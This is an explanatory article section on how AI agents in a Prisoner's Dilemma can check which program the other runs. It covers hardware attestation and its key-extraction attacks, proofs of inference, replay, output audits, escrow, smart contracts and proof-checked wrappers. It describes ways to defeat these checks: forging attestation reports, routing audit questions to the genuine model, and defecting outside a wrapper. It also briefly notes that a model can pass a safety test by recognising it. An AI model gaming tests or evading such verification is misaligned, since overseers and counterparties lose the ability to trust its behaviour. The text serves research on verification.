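Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported in October 2025 that they had obtained attestation keys from current Intel servers that were fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status (Chuang, Seto et al., *TEE.fail*, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026). An attacker with such a key can produce valid reports for software that runs with no protection. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running the work outside the protected environment, by presenting another computer's attestation as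 their own.

The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. The equipment costs less than $1,000 second-hand, and Chuang and colleagues say a hobbyist could assemble it. Earlier work had put the price of a comparable setup at about $170,000.

Researchers extracted a program's signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips. This differs from obtaining the chip's attestation key, but it would also be serious for B, because if A's owner extracts the key that secures the connection, another program can pose as the enclave while the genuine one keeps producing valid reports.

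Intel and AMD both responded on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of Xeon processors as affected and repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the underlying weakness in existing processors with an update.

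Some attacks need no physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. An attacker who controls the host machine can use this secret to forge reports for any firmware version. B therefore can't protect itself by accepting only reports that show the latest firmware, but it could refuse all reports from Milan processors. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on that generation. They reported its two parts to AMD in January and April 2026, and AMD issued a security notice about the first.

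Other flaws are easier to repair. Google and Intel examined TDX in 2025 and found one flaw that let the host take over a protected machine completely and four that leaked confidential memory from Intel's own security software (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*). Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers. Once flaws like these are fixed, B can use the version numbers in an attestation report to reject a machine that lacks the fix.

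A host may also learn secrets without taking control. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to researchers' claim that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from how a protected program uses memory. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance. Such a leak could expose private code or data that its owner had entrusted to an enclave on someone else's machine, but it wouldn't by itself let A run a false program.

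### When the operator owns the machine

The manufacturers' position makes more sense for their usual customers. A bank that rents a protected machine from a cloud company wants protection from hacked software and curious employees, and can reasonably expect the company not to attack its own servers with soldering equipment. Asad and colleagues point out that AMD's design relies on the cloud company to safeguard the hardware, though not to operate the software honestly.

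Users of the technology also rely on trusting whoever hosts the hardware. After another attack on TDX became public in October 2025, Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* concluded that the company's products were not directly affected because it hosts them with cloud providers it trusts not to interfere.

If A's owner keeps the machine in its own building, B has to guard against the same party that holds the hardware. A's owner has a motive to cheat, complete control of the software and as much time alone with the machine as it wants, while B sees only a report sent over the network. Attestation is therefore weakest when two agents distrust each other and run on their owners' hardware, which is where it matters most for open-source game theory.

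One remedy is to give B evidence of where the machine is. Rezabek and colleagues combine the enclave's report with a signed report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that the data-centre company certifies. Their method checks that both reports come from the same physical machine, so A can't pair a report from its own building with one from a data centre. They tested it on Google's cloud. According to Sakurai, the TPM takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce its report.

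Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, replaces the TPM with the unique identification number that every processor with a TEE has. An organisation signs certificates for the numbers of the machines it manages, and B compares the number in the attestation report with the number in the certificate. If A's owner steals a key from a machine at home, the manufacturer's certificate still ties the key to that machine's number, which the data centre has not certified. The extra check takes about five milliseconds, and the organisation can withdraw a certificate when it sells a machine or discovers an attack.

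Intel and AMD offer related schemes for their own chips. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Its members may have to visit a machine in person, and a majority must approve each entry. This takes much more work than signing a certificate, but no single organisation decides which entries to accept.

All of these remedies require B to trust whoever vouches for the location. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking a customer's machine. That is plausible for an ordinary deal between two customers, but less so if the deal is worth billions or the cloud company has a stake in it. If A's owner is a cloud company, its certificate for its own machine doesn't protect B from A. Both owners could instead place their agents in a data centre that neither owns.

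### How attestation changes the incentive to be faithful

In the simple model of checks, attestation affects the detection rate *d*, the false rejection rate *f* and the payoff *k* that A gives up in order to fake faithfulness. The size of each effect depends on what A's owner can do.

If the owner can swap files but can't break the hardware, attestation brings *d* close to 1 for changes to anything B measures. It doesn't raise *d* for changes to unmeasured parts, such as the private agent in Proof-of-Guardrail or a model on an outside server.

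When an owner has a stolen attestation key, *d* falls close to 0, and only *k* discourages cheating. If B never rejects a faithful agent, *k* must then be at least T − R = 1. The equipment for TEE.fail costs up to $1,000, but the owner buys it once and can use the stolen key for many deals. The owner recovers the $1,000 after ten successful deals if one unit of payoff is worth $100, or after one deal if a unit is worth $10,000. These figures leave out the cost of the machine, the owner's time and the risk that the manufacturer revokes the key.

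B usually won't know which kind of owner it faces. Suppose half of all agents are faithful and pass the check, and one in ten unfaithful owners can forge a report. Out of 1,000 agents, 500 faithful agents and 50 agents with forged reports pass, so an agent that passes is faithful with probability 10/11. That probability is far higher than B needs to cooperate if S = −1, but if S = −20 it leaves B exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

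Attestation can also make *f* very small, because comparing two hashes produces no random errors. This helps with Bagwell's problem, in which B ignores a failed check because it expects faithful agents to fail sometimes. A faithful agent can still fail if its owner has installed an update that B doesn't know about, or if its firmware is older than B allows, but the two sides can often find and fix these causes before they play. Location checks are harder to satisfy, because if B accepts only machines in approved data centres, it will reject every faithful agent that runs on its owner's hardware.

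## Can execution be checked without trusting special hardware?

Attestation gives B little protection if A's owner can extract a key from the chip, and B may not want to rely on a chip maker or a data centre. B can instead ask for a mathematical proof of A's computation, rerun the computation, or compare A's answers with those of the disclosed model. None of these would reveal a second program on A's hardware, so B would also need a way to limit what else A can compute.

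### Proving one answer

A *proof of inference* is a file that lets anyone check that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. The check relies on mathematics instead of a secret inside a chip.

A's owner first hashes the weights and publishes the resulting short string, called a *commitment*. In practice nobody can find different weights that produce the same string. If the weights are public, B can recompute the string and confirm that it matches the disclosed model.

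The model then runs, and the proving software records every intermediate value. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, counts about 600 billion of these values for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on a text of 16,384 tokens.

B can use random tests to check the arithmetic in such a record without repeating the work. Suppose A claims that multiplying the matrices X and Y gives Z. B picks a random list of numbers *r*, multiplies Y by *r* and then X by the result, and compares this with Z times *r*. If Z is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. The check takes far less work than the original calculation because multiplying a matrix by a list is much faster than multiplying two matrices.

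Sable uses a more elaborate method called the sumcheck protocol. It reduces a claim about one layer's output to a claim about a random combination of that layer's inputs, and repeats this for each earlier layer until only the prompt and the committed weights are left to check. The random numbers come from a hash of the proof so far, so A can't pick ones that would help a false proof pass. Solberg estimates that an attempt at a false proof has about a 2<sup>−103</sup> chance of succeeding, or one in 10<sup>31</sup>, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

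### How fast proofs have become

Until recently, proofs for large models were too slow to use. Solberg notes that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took up to fifteen minutes per inference for models of up to 13 billion weights. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-weight model on one processor core, without describing the experiment. *NanoZK* (March 2026) still gave only a projected full proving time for a model the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

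In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster system that proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At FlashProve's reported speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds of the prover's time. Solberg says that FlashProve works on batches of 24 requests, so a single proof probably takes longer than that to arrive.

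The FlashProve figures below come mainly from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Longest text proved | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | about 44 tokens per second | about 110 tokens per second |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
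| Size of one proof | about 141 MB | about 19 MB |
| Time to check one proof | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |
| Covers random sampling | Yes | No |

Sable's size and checking time are for a text of 4,096 tokens. The slowdowns aren't directly comparable, because Solberg measured against his own software and Anthropic against vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

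FlashProve's proofs are *zero-knowledge*, meaning they reveal nothing about the weights except that the claim is true. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a closed model's weights. This leak doesn't matter if A has already disclosed the weights, but A's prompt may still contain secrets.

Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. That is negligible for a large contract but a lot for an agent that exchanges thousands of messages a day.

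B also has to trust its own checking software. FlashProve comes with two checkers, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean. The Lean checker has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only statements covered by the system's security theorem. Help Net Security reports that both checkers gave the same result on every test proof. Nobody has formally verified the proving program, but a bug there wouldn't make B accept a false claim, because B relies only on the checker.

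### The model that gets proved

Both systems prove the execution of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the calculation being proved must have exactly one correct result. Ordinary models use *floating-point* numbers, which computers round after each operation, and the rounding can differ from one machine to the next.

Solberg's conversions to whole numbers often change the exact words a model produces, but they barely affect its scores on two standard sets of test questions. His version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On the test questions, his versions of two newer Qwen models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

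An honest owner who runs the ordinary model therefore usually can't prove its answers with the whole-number one. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the choices of FlashProve's whole-number model and found none that matched at every token. If B treated every missing proof as cheating, it would reject nearly all these honest owners. To avoid this, A has to disclose the whole-number version and run it. The false rejection rate *f* can then be close to zero, and the detection rate *d* can be close to one for anything the proof covers.

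### Why one proof does not bind the next answer

The proof shows that these weights turn this input into this output, but it doesn't cover the next request. A can prove that its disclosed model wrote "I will cooperate" and then let another program choose the move. FlashProve's proofs are even narrower by default, because each covers only the next token after the supplied text.

B can deal with this by accepting a move from A only if a valid proof comes with it. Three details then matter:

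- The input must contain a new random number from B, as an attestation report does.
- The proof must cover A's system prompt and memory. If A may supply any hidden text, it can add "defect this time" and truthfully prove that the disclosed model defected.
- B must have a say in the random numbers used for sampling. Otherwise A can run the model until it gets the answer it wants and prove only that run. Sable prevents this by deriving the numbers partly from a value that the client supplies.

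An agent also includes ordinary code that passes on the model's output. Other proof systems cover such code, and Zhou describes one, called BAID, that ties an agent's identity to its program. However, BAID's commitment doesn't cover tools the agent acquires later.

Even a proof that covers everything about the move does not show what else A's machines did. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the proof shows that the provider holds a record of a correct computation, but not which processor did what. A second process could therefore still undo the move, as in the disk-space version of the dilemma.

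### Proving only a random sample

A provider can save work by recording the whole computation, committing to the record, and proving only randomly chosen parts. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that sampling cut proving time for Llama-2-7B from minutes to milliseconds.

Song uses sampling to prove that the ordinary floating-point model was run. The proof compares each sampled step with a reference calculation and allows a small rounding error. Because every comparison starts from the recorded inputs to that step, errors don't build up across the model. In tests on five models, none of the roughly 1.85 million honest steps of the main kind fell outside the allowed error. But the full proofs are still slow. One for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

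If a share *s* of the computation is wrong, *k* random samples miss all of it with probability (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If half is wrong, ten samples miss it with probability 1 in 1,024. Song uses 105 samples for each of three kinds of check, because a dishonest provider could privately generate a huge number of false records and submit one that happens to pass.

Sampling works poorly when the cheating is small. Song's default settings give no guarantee if less than half of the computation is wrong, or if less than half of the tokens break the sampling rule. Lowering both limits from half to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and requires about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song mainly targets providers that save money by running cheaper models, which affects most of an answer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A may need to change only one word out of hundreds, from "cooperate" to "defect".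 Song says the system doesn't protect against small changes to the output, so B would need a full proof of at least the tokens that state the move.

### Running the model again

B can also check A's answer by running the declared model on the same inputs. Song points out that this requires the weights, the complete prompt and the random seed, which customers of a closed service never have. An agent in open-source game theory discloses its weights and prompt anyway, so this check is more practical for B than for those customers.

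The main difficulty is that running the same code twice on the same input may give different results, even if nobody cheats. Computers round floating-point sums, so the order of addition matters. In a common number format, (10<sup>16</sup> + 1) − 10<sup>16</sup> gives 0 because the computer rounds the 1 away, while (10<sup>16</sup> − 10<sup>16</sup>) + 1 gives 1. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order depending on the chip, the software and how many other requests they are processing. Usually this changes only the last few digits. But if two possible next words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates every later word from a different text.

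*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* compared answers from several commercial services with answers from a local copy of the same model. The services and the local copy always chose the most likely next token, which removes deliberate randomness. Across 100 questions and two models, the outputs never matched exactly. Zhou compared nine models at seven providers and found that the reproducibility of their answers varied by a factor of 5.8. Requiring an exact text match would therefore reject many honest agents, and the number would depend on the model and the provider.

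Engineers can remove the differences by making the software add numbers in a fixed order, however many requests it handles at once. The AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines report that this slows a model only slightly, by about 5% in Thinking Machines' case. The slowdown could be larger in the biggest commercial systems. Sable's whole-number model is also reproducible by design, so B could replay it without asking for a proof.

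The other option is to allow for small differences. *TOPLOC* stores a compact summary of the model's activations, and a verifier running the same model checks that its own activations are close enough. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU. A newer method, Activation-DiFR, also compares compressed activations. According to MATS, a research training programme, it can distinguish a model compressed to 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly using just two output tokens.

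These results are encouraging, but the tests didn't necessarily use the best fakes an owner could build. Tolerance also causes a problem when the disclosed model gives "cooperate" and "defect" almost equal probability. Rounding alone could then produce either, so A could defect and blame the rounding. B can check for this by running the model in advance, and refuse to deal if the probabilities are that close.

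Replaying every message takes about as much computing as A used, but B can replay a random sample instead. If A passes *n* checks, Zhou's formula lets B be 95% confident that A departs from the declared model in at most 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> of its outputs. Ten passed checks give a limit of about 26%, and a hundred give about 3%, though that 3% could still include the only output that matters to B.

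B also gets the result too late if it replays A's move after the game. A mismatch is good evidence that A cheated, but B has already received its −1. To prevent the loss, B has to check before the moves take effect.

### Comparing a model's answers with the original's

When B can't see the inputs or get a proof, it can still send questions and study the answers. In an output audit, B tests whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model.

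*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with an agent's choice of tools. Each of its 20 tasks offers several equally suitable tools, such as three email services, and models have stable preferences among them. The auditor gives each task 50 times to the suspect service and 50 times to a trusted copy of the claimed model, then measures the distance between the two sets of choice frequencies. Suppose the trusted copy picks the three email services 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, and the suspect picks them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The distance for this task is the sum of the squared differences, 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.135.

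The auditor then tests whether chance could explain the total distance. It mixes the answers from both sources, splits them at random into two new groups and measures the distance again. After 1,000 shuffles, it rejects the suspect if the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. An identical model should therefore fail about 5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues' tool-based test told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open models. No model failed the test when compared with itself. Two older tests based on ordinary text also separated all 630 pairs, so the tool-based test had no advantage there.

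The tool-based test made far fewer wrong rejections than the text-based tests when the provider added its own system prompt. Wang and colleagues ran five models with three different prompts each. The tool-based test wrongly rejected one of the 15 combinations, or 7%, while the two text-based tests wrongly rejected ten and eight. One text-based test rejected three of the five models after the provider added a single space. With only 15 trials, the tool-based test's true rate of wrong rejections could be anywhere from almost zero to about 30%.

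This tolerance is meant to protect honest providers, whose system prompts are usually harmless, so it is less useful to B. A's owner can turn a cooperator into a defector with one line in the prompt, and the audit will still pass the agent if that line doesn't affect which email service the model prefers. B can therefore learn about A's weights from a match, but little about how A will play.

Differences between versions of one model are harder to detect in text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of compressed copies, which are cheaper to run. The classifiers were correct about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. On one general knowledge test, a 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 78.2% and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. In the same study, a statistical test on text did no better than chance when the provider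 used a compressed copy for only a fifth of requests. Asking a model for its name also worked badly, because a provider can instruct it to give a different one.

The probabilities a model assigns to each possible word give a stronger signal. Even small changes to the weights shift them, but they also vary somewhat between chips and software, and many services don't release them.

Another approach needs the provider's help. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give each approved model a secret set of words to favour when it summarises its reasoning. An auditor who has the list counts how often those words appear. This can detect when a different model wrote the summary, but if the provider generates the summary and the answer separately, the summary is not evidence of which model wrote the answer.

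### A provider that recognises the audit

Every output audit assumes that the provider treats the auditor's questions like any others. A provider that recognises them can pass the audit by sending them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Similarly, a model can pass a safety test if it recognises that it is being tested.

A provider can cheat an audit without recognising every question. Wang and colleagues mixed answers from the claimed model with answers from a smaller substitute. Their test failed to detect GPT-5.4-mini substituted for GPT-5.4 once 40% of the answers came from the claimed model, and GPT-4o-mini substituted for GPT-4o once 50% did. A provider that recognised a random half of the audit questions could therefore pass by answering those with the claimed model, while giving ordinary users only the substitute.

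New questions help catch a model that is imitating another. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices on 48 tasks, it passed on those tasks but failed on 12 it hadn't seen. They recommend keeping some questions secret and replacing them often, which is cheap because a full audit of 1,000 questions costs less than a dollar. But the questions still have to look like ordinary traffic, and B's real game has to look like one of the questions, or A can cheat only in that game.

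Replay has an advantage over an audit, where A sees the question before deciding which model will answer it. With replay, B can make A commit to a record of all its actions and only then choose which to check. A can't behave better on the checked actions, because it has already taken them.

### Limiting what else A can run

Proofs, replay and audits all concern outputs that B receives. To rule out other programs, B also has to know what hardware A has.

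*Software attestation* uses timing to detect altered memory. In 2004 Arvind Seshadri and colleagues proposed one such method, SWATT, for small devices with no security chip. The verifier sends a random number, and the device uses it to read its own memory in an unpredictable order and compute a checksum. If an attacker has altered part of the memory, the device must check before each read whether it is about to read that part and, if so, fetch a clean copy from elsewhere. The extra instructions cause a delay that adds up over many reads, and the verifier rejects an answer that arrives late.

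The verifier therefore has to know the exact processor and its speed, and the checksum program must already be as fast as possible. If the honest check takes ten seconds and cheating adds one, a chip that is 20% faster hides the cheating. The device also must not get help from another computer. In 2009 Claude Castelluccia and colleagues broke several schemes of this kind on small sensors, in one case by compressing the legitimate program to make room for hidden code. A server on the internet is much harder to check than a sensor, because the network adds unpredictable delays and A can easily pass the question to a faster machine.

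A *proof of erasure* overwrites the hidden program instead of trying to find it. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed one in 2010. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's entire memory and then asks for a hash that depends on all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so the device has no room left for anything else. The verifier can then install the agreed program on a clean machine.

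B needs less precise knowledge for this than for timing, but must still know how much memory A has, including disks, and A must not be able to store the data elsewhere. Filling 1.5 terabytes of memory over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes 20 minutes. The guarantee ends as soon as A can load new software.

One proposal, from an online discussion, is for B to keep A's hardware busy. Suppose A's machines can do 100 units of work per second and the disclosed program needs 30. B sends A puzzles that take the other 70 units to solve but are easy to check, such as finding an input whose hash has a certain form. If A solves them on time while running the disclosed program, it should have no capacity left to run a secret one.

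Participants in that discussion objected that A could make its hardware look slower than it is when B measures it, find a faster way to solve the puzzles, or use optimisations that B doesn't know about. An agent with no spare capacity is also vulnerable to attack, so the person who made the proposal expected it to be useful only for short negotiations or where one side has much more power than the other. He suggested standardised hardware as a partial remedy. If the puzzles require computing hashes, A could also solve them with a few specialised chips, which are far more efficient at this than GPUs, and free its GPUs for something else.

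Even if B knew A's computing capacity to within 1%, A could cheat using far less than that 1%, because a program that replaces "cooperate" with "defect" takes almost no computing power. Filling A's spare capacity might stop it from secretly running a second large model, which could matter in a long negotiation that needs careful planning, but it can't rule out a few lines of code. B does better to require a proof with the move itself to guard against those.

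B could also monitor A's whole data centre. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design for checking AI hardware when the parties hardly trust each other. In the online discussion of that paper, the verifier inspects network links at times and places the owner can't predict, and collects evidence that identifies each run of a model. B would need physical access to the building, and would still have to find out whether A has another data centre.

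The table compares how the four approaches handle mismatches between a disclosed program and a running one. "Capacity limits" covers timing checks, erasure and filling spare capacity.

| Mismatch | Proof of inference | Replay | Output audit | Capacity limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | Catches it in every answer fully proved | Catches it in every answer replayed, beyond the tolerance | Often catches it, unless A recognises the questions | Timing checks may catch it on a known small device |
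| Another system prompt | Catches it if the proof covers the prompt | Catches it if B replays with the disclosed prompt | May miss it, and tool-based tests largely ignore prompts | Same as for another model |
| Altered compiler | Catches wrong results if B's checker is sound | Catches wrong results if B's own software is clean | Catches it only if the audited answers change | Timing checks need a clean copy for comparison |
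| Hidden subagent or parallel process | Misses it, but can stop it from sending the move | Misses it | Misses it | May exclude large programs if B knows all of A's hardware |
| Update or self-modification after inspection | Catches it in later answers that carry a proof | Catches it in later answers, possibly too late | Catches it only if B audits again | Misses it once the check ends |
| Changed memory | Catches it if the proof fixes the memory's contents | Catches it if B knows what the memory should contain | Usually misses it | Erasure removes it, but A can restore it |

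## Can agents bind themselves without having to trust disclosed code?

Attestation, proofs and audits help B find out what program A is running. B can also arrange the deal so that the program matters less, for example by making A lose money if it defects, whatever program it runs. B then has to trust whoever holds the money or judges the outcome, but they may be much easier to check than an AI agent.

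### Deposits

Suppose each owner pays a deposit *D* to a third party before the game, an arrangement called *escrow*. The third party returns the deposit if that owner's agent cooperates and keeps it if the agent defects. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *D* by defecting, so A does better to cooperate when *D* is larger than T − R = 1. If B defects, A gets −1 by cooperating and −*D* by defecting, so A again does better to cooperate when *D* is larger than 1. With deposits of 1.5, both agents should cooperate whatever they believe about each other, and both owners get their deposits back.

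B doesn't need to read A's program for the deposit to work. A's owner can swap the model or hide a subagent, but still loses 1.5 if A defects. If a provider has swapped the model without the owner's knowledge, the deposit won't prevent the defection, but it can compensate B. If a deposit of 3 is forfeited and paid to B, B ends up with −1 + 3 = 2, the same as if A had cooperated. With a larger deposit, B would profit from a breach and might try to provoke or fake one.

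The third party must also be able to observe the breach. If it penalises a defector with probability *q* and wrongly penalises a cooperator with probability *e*, the deposit works only if (*q* − *e*)*D* is larger than 1. With *q* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.05, *D* must be at least about 1.18. If the third party can't tell defectors from cooperators at all, no deposit is large enough. Escrow therefore works much better for a promise to deliver a file than for a promise to keep one secret.

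The two deposits must also take effect together. According to *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005 that side payments don't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each player promises them separately. Suppose B promises to pay A 1.5 if B defects, and A promises nothing. If A defects, B gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting, so B cooperates and A gets 3. An escrow holder can prevent this by refunding B unless A's deposit arrives too.

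Very large deals may need larger deposits than anyone can pay. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could use escrow to convince others that it will keep a commitment to restraint over powerful AI. Any politically feasible deposit might be small compared with what the country could gain from such AI, and a country with powerful AI might be able to steal its deposit back.

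### Replacing the escrow holder with code

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain, so no single party can easily change or stop the program. *The Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of one agent hiring another to do a computation. The first agent deposits the payment in a smart contract, the second submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract checks the proof and releases the money. The agents don't have to trust each other, but they do have to trust the contract's code and the blockchain.

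That code can have bugs. In 2016 attackers exploited one to take about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund built with smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The Ethereum community then changed the blockchain to give investors their money back, which showed that enough people acting together can override a smart contract.

A smart contract also can't judge a translation or a hotel booking, so some systems appoint another agent as an evaluator. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, points out that both sides then have to trust the evaluator. A seller might bribe it, secretly run it, or fill the pool of candidates with evaluators of its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A gains by defecting and bribing the evaluator if the bribe is less than 1. A larger deposit doesn't change this, because A gets the whole deposit back if the bribe succeeds.

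Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that research on cooperative AI too often assumes an honest mediator. Most of them worked for blockchain organisations, and they use blockchains to show what happens when a mediator has its own interests. The mediator that assembles the next batch of transactions can see other people's orders and profit by placing its own just before or after them. A mediator that vouches for an agent's private settings could take a bribe to misreport them, and no single agent would have the evidence to expose it.

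One way to make sure that a commitment device does what it should is to require cryptographic proofs of what it does. Another is to monitor it and penalise breaches. In 2023 most working systems relied on penalties, because proofs slowed even a small model such as GPT-2 by a factor of 10 to 20. Proofs now cover far larger models, but the slowdown is still considerable.

Penalties fail when an occasional deal is worth much more than usual, because a deposit of 5 won't deter A from defecting to gain 100. Sun and colleagues cite incidents in which people exploited this kind of imbalance and caused a $20 million loss.

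A commitment device that works perfectly can still produce a lopsided deal. Sun and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperating.

### Acting through a wrapper

Another option is for both agents to act only through a shared program, or *wrapper*. *Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof about a wrapper to which each agent attests "cooperate" or "defect". The proof covers *Stag Hunts*, games in which each player does best by making the same choice as the other.

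Lowering T from 3 to 1.5 turns this Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. If B cooperates, A now gets 2 by cooperating and only 1.5 by defecting. But A still gets −1 if it cooperates alone, so it should cooperate only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. Two agents that would both like to cooperate may therefore defect out of caution.

Ondras proves that in every two-player Stag Hunt, and in a class of larger ones, attesting "cooperate" with the wrapper is never worse than attesting "defect" and is sometimes better. To see how a wrapper can have this effect, suppose it makes both agents cooperate if both attest "cooperate", and makes both defect otherwise. An agent that attests "cooperate" then gets 2 or 0, never −1, while one that attests "defect" always gets 0.

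The result depends on the attestations being true. Ondras states this assumption explicitly, gives one example that satisfies it and one that doesn't, and only sketches how hardware attestation might help satisfy it in practice. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes the same kind of proof and likewise assumes that an external attestation faithfully reflects intent. So the proof doesn't show how B would know that A's attestation is true.

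The simple rule above would also work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Ondras's theorem doesn't cover, as long as the wrapper controlled both moves. If A could attest "cooperate" and then act outside the wrapper, it would gain 1 by defecting on a cooperating B. In the Stag Hunt, A would lose 0.5 by doing the same, so a wrapper that A can bypass does less harm there.

### A wrapper that demands proofs

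*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a wrapper for agents that make payments, send documents and book services. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which controls the agent's only connection to the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a formal proof that the action will keep to the contract, whatever response comes back. The Airlock itself determines what must be proved, checks the proof, and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

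In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Under the contract, the agent may spend at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels that an agreed AI model has rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the Airlock rejects the booking. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same recorded 5. It can never prove that this booking complies with the contract, so it has to choose another hotel.

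The Airlock also holds a fee of 300 euros. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the visa has been granted, the agency gets the fee without any further approval from the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. The proof rests on four assumptions:

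- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The formal descriptions of the agent's tools cover everything that can happen when it uses them.
- The Airlock starts the contract only when its conditions hold, and its automatic steps keep them true.
- The Airlock's software runs as specified.

None of these is about the agent, so the guarantee would still hold if A's owner replaced its model or filled its memory with bad advice. A second agent elsewhere couldn't spend the fee or send the passport either, because the Airlock holds them. But the Airlock can't stop that agent from doing things that require nothing the Airlock holds, such as working for a competitor.

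B still has to verify the Airlock. Ciliberto and colleagues propose remote attestation for this, so B again depends on the hardware and on whoever can tamper with it. The Airlock is an improvement, though, because it is open software that works with many different agents, so experts can examine it once for all of them.

The formal contract may also leave out something the parties care about. For example, a contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but not matching dates, allows a useless trip. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating from the AI model. An honest agent may fail to find a proof in time, which prevents it from acting even if the action would have been fine.

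Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet tested how well the system works in practice, and they cover only one agent under one contract. They leave the case of several agents sharing resources to a second paper, so the guarantee doesn't yet extend to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both agents act through the Airlock.

Some evidence suggests that language models can negotiate useful contracts themselves. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a game that combines bargaining with moving towards a goal. The agents' contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. Some of these contracts compiled to code, while others were in plain language and needed interpretation.

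### Promises that B can check afterwards

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that others can check by watching the game. The simplest is a promise not to take a certain action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could promise not to defect, on condition that the other promises the same. If player A then defects, player B can see that A has broken its promise without knowing anything about A's program.

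In other games, the players may disagree about what to promise. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two players each dare or swerve, and crash if both dare. In this version, player B can also concede. Payoffs are listed with A's first.

| | B dares | B swerves | B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
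| **A dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **A swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

B would not normally concede, because it gets more by swerving whatever A does. But conceding gives the largest total payoff, so both players could benefit if A paid B to do it. The difficulty is agreeing on a price. If each player expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects a payoff of 5, and they can't both get that from a total of 8.

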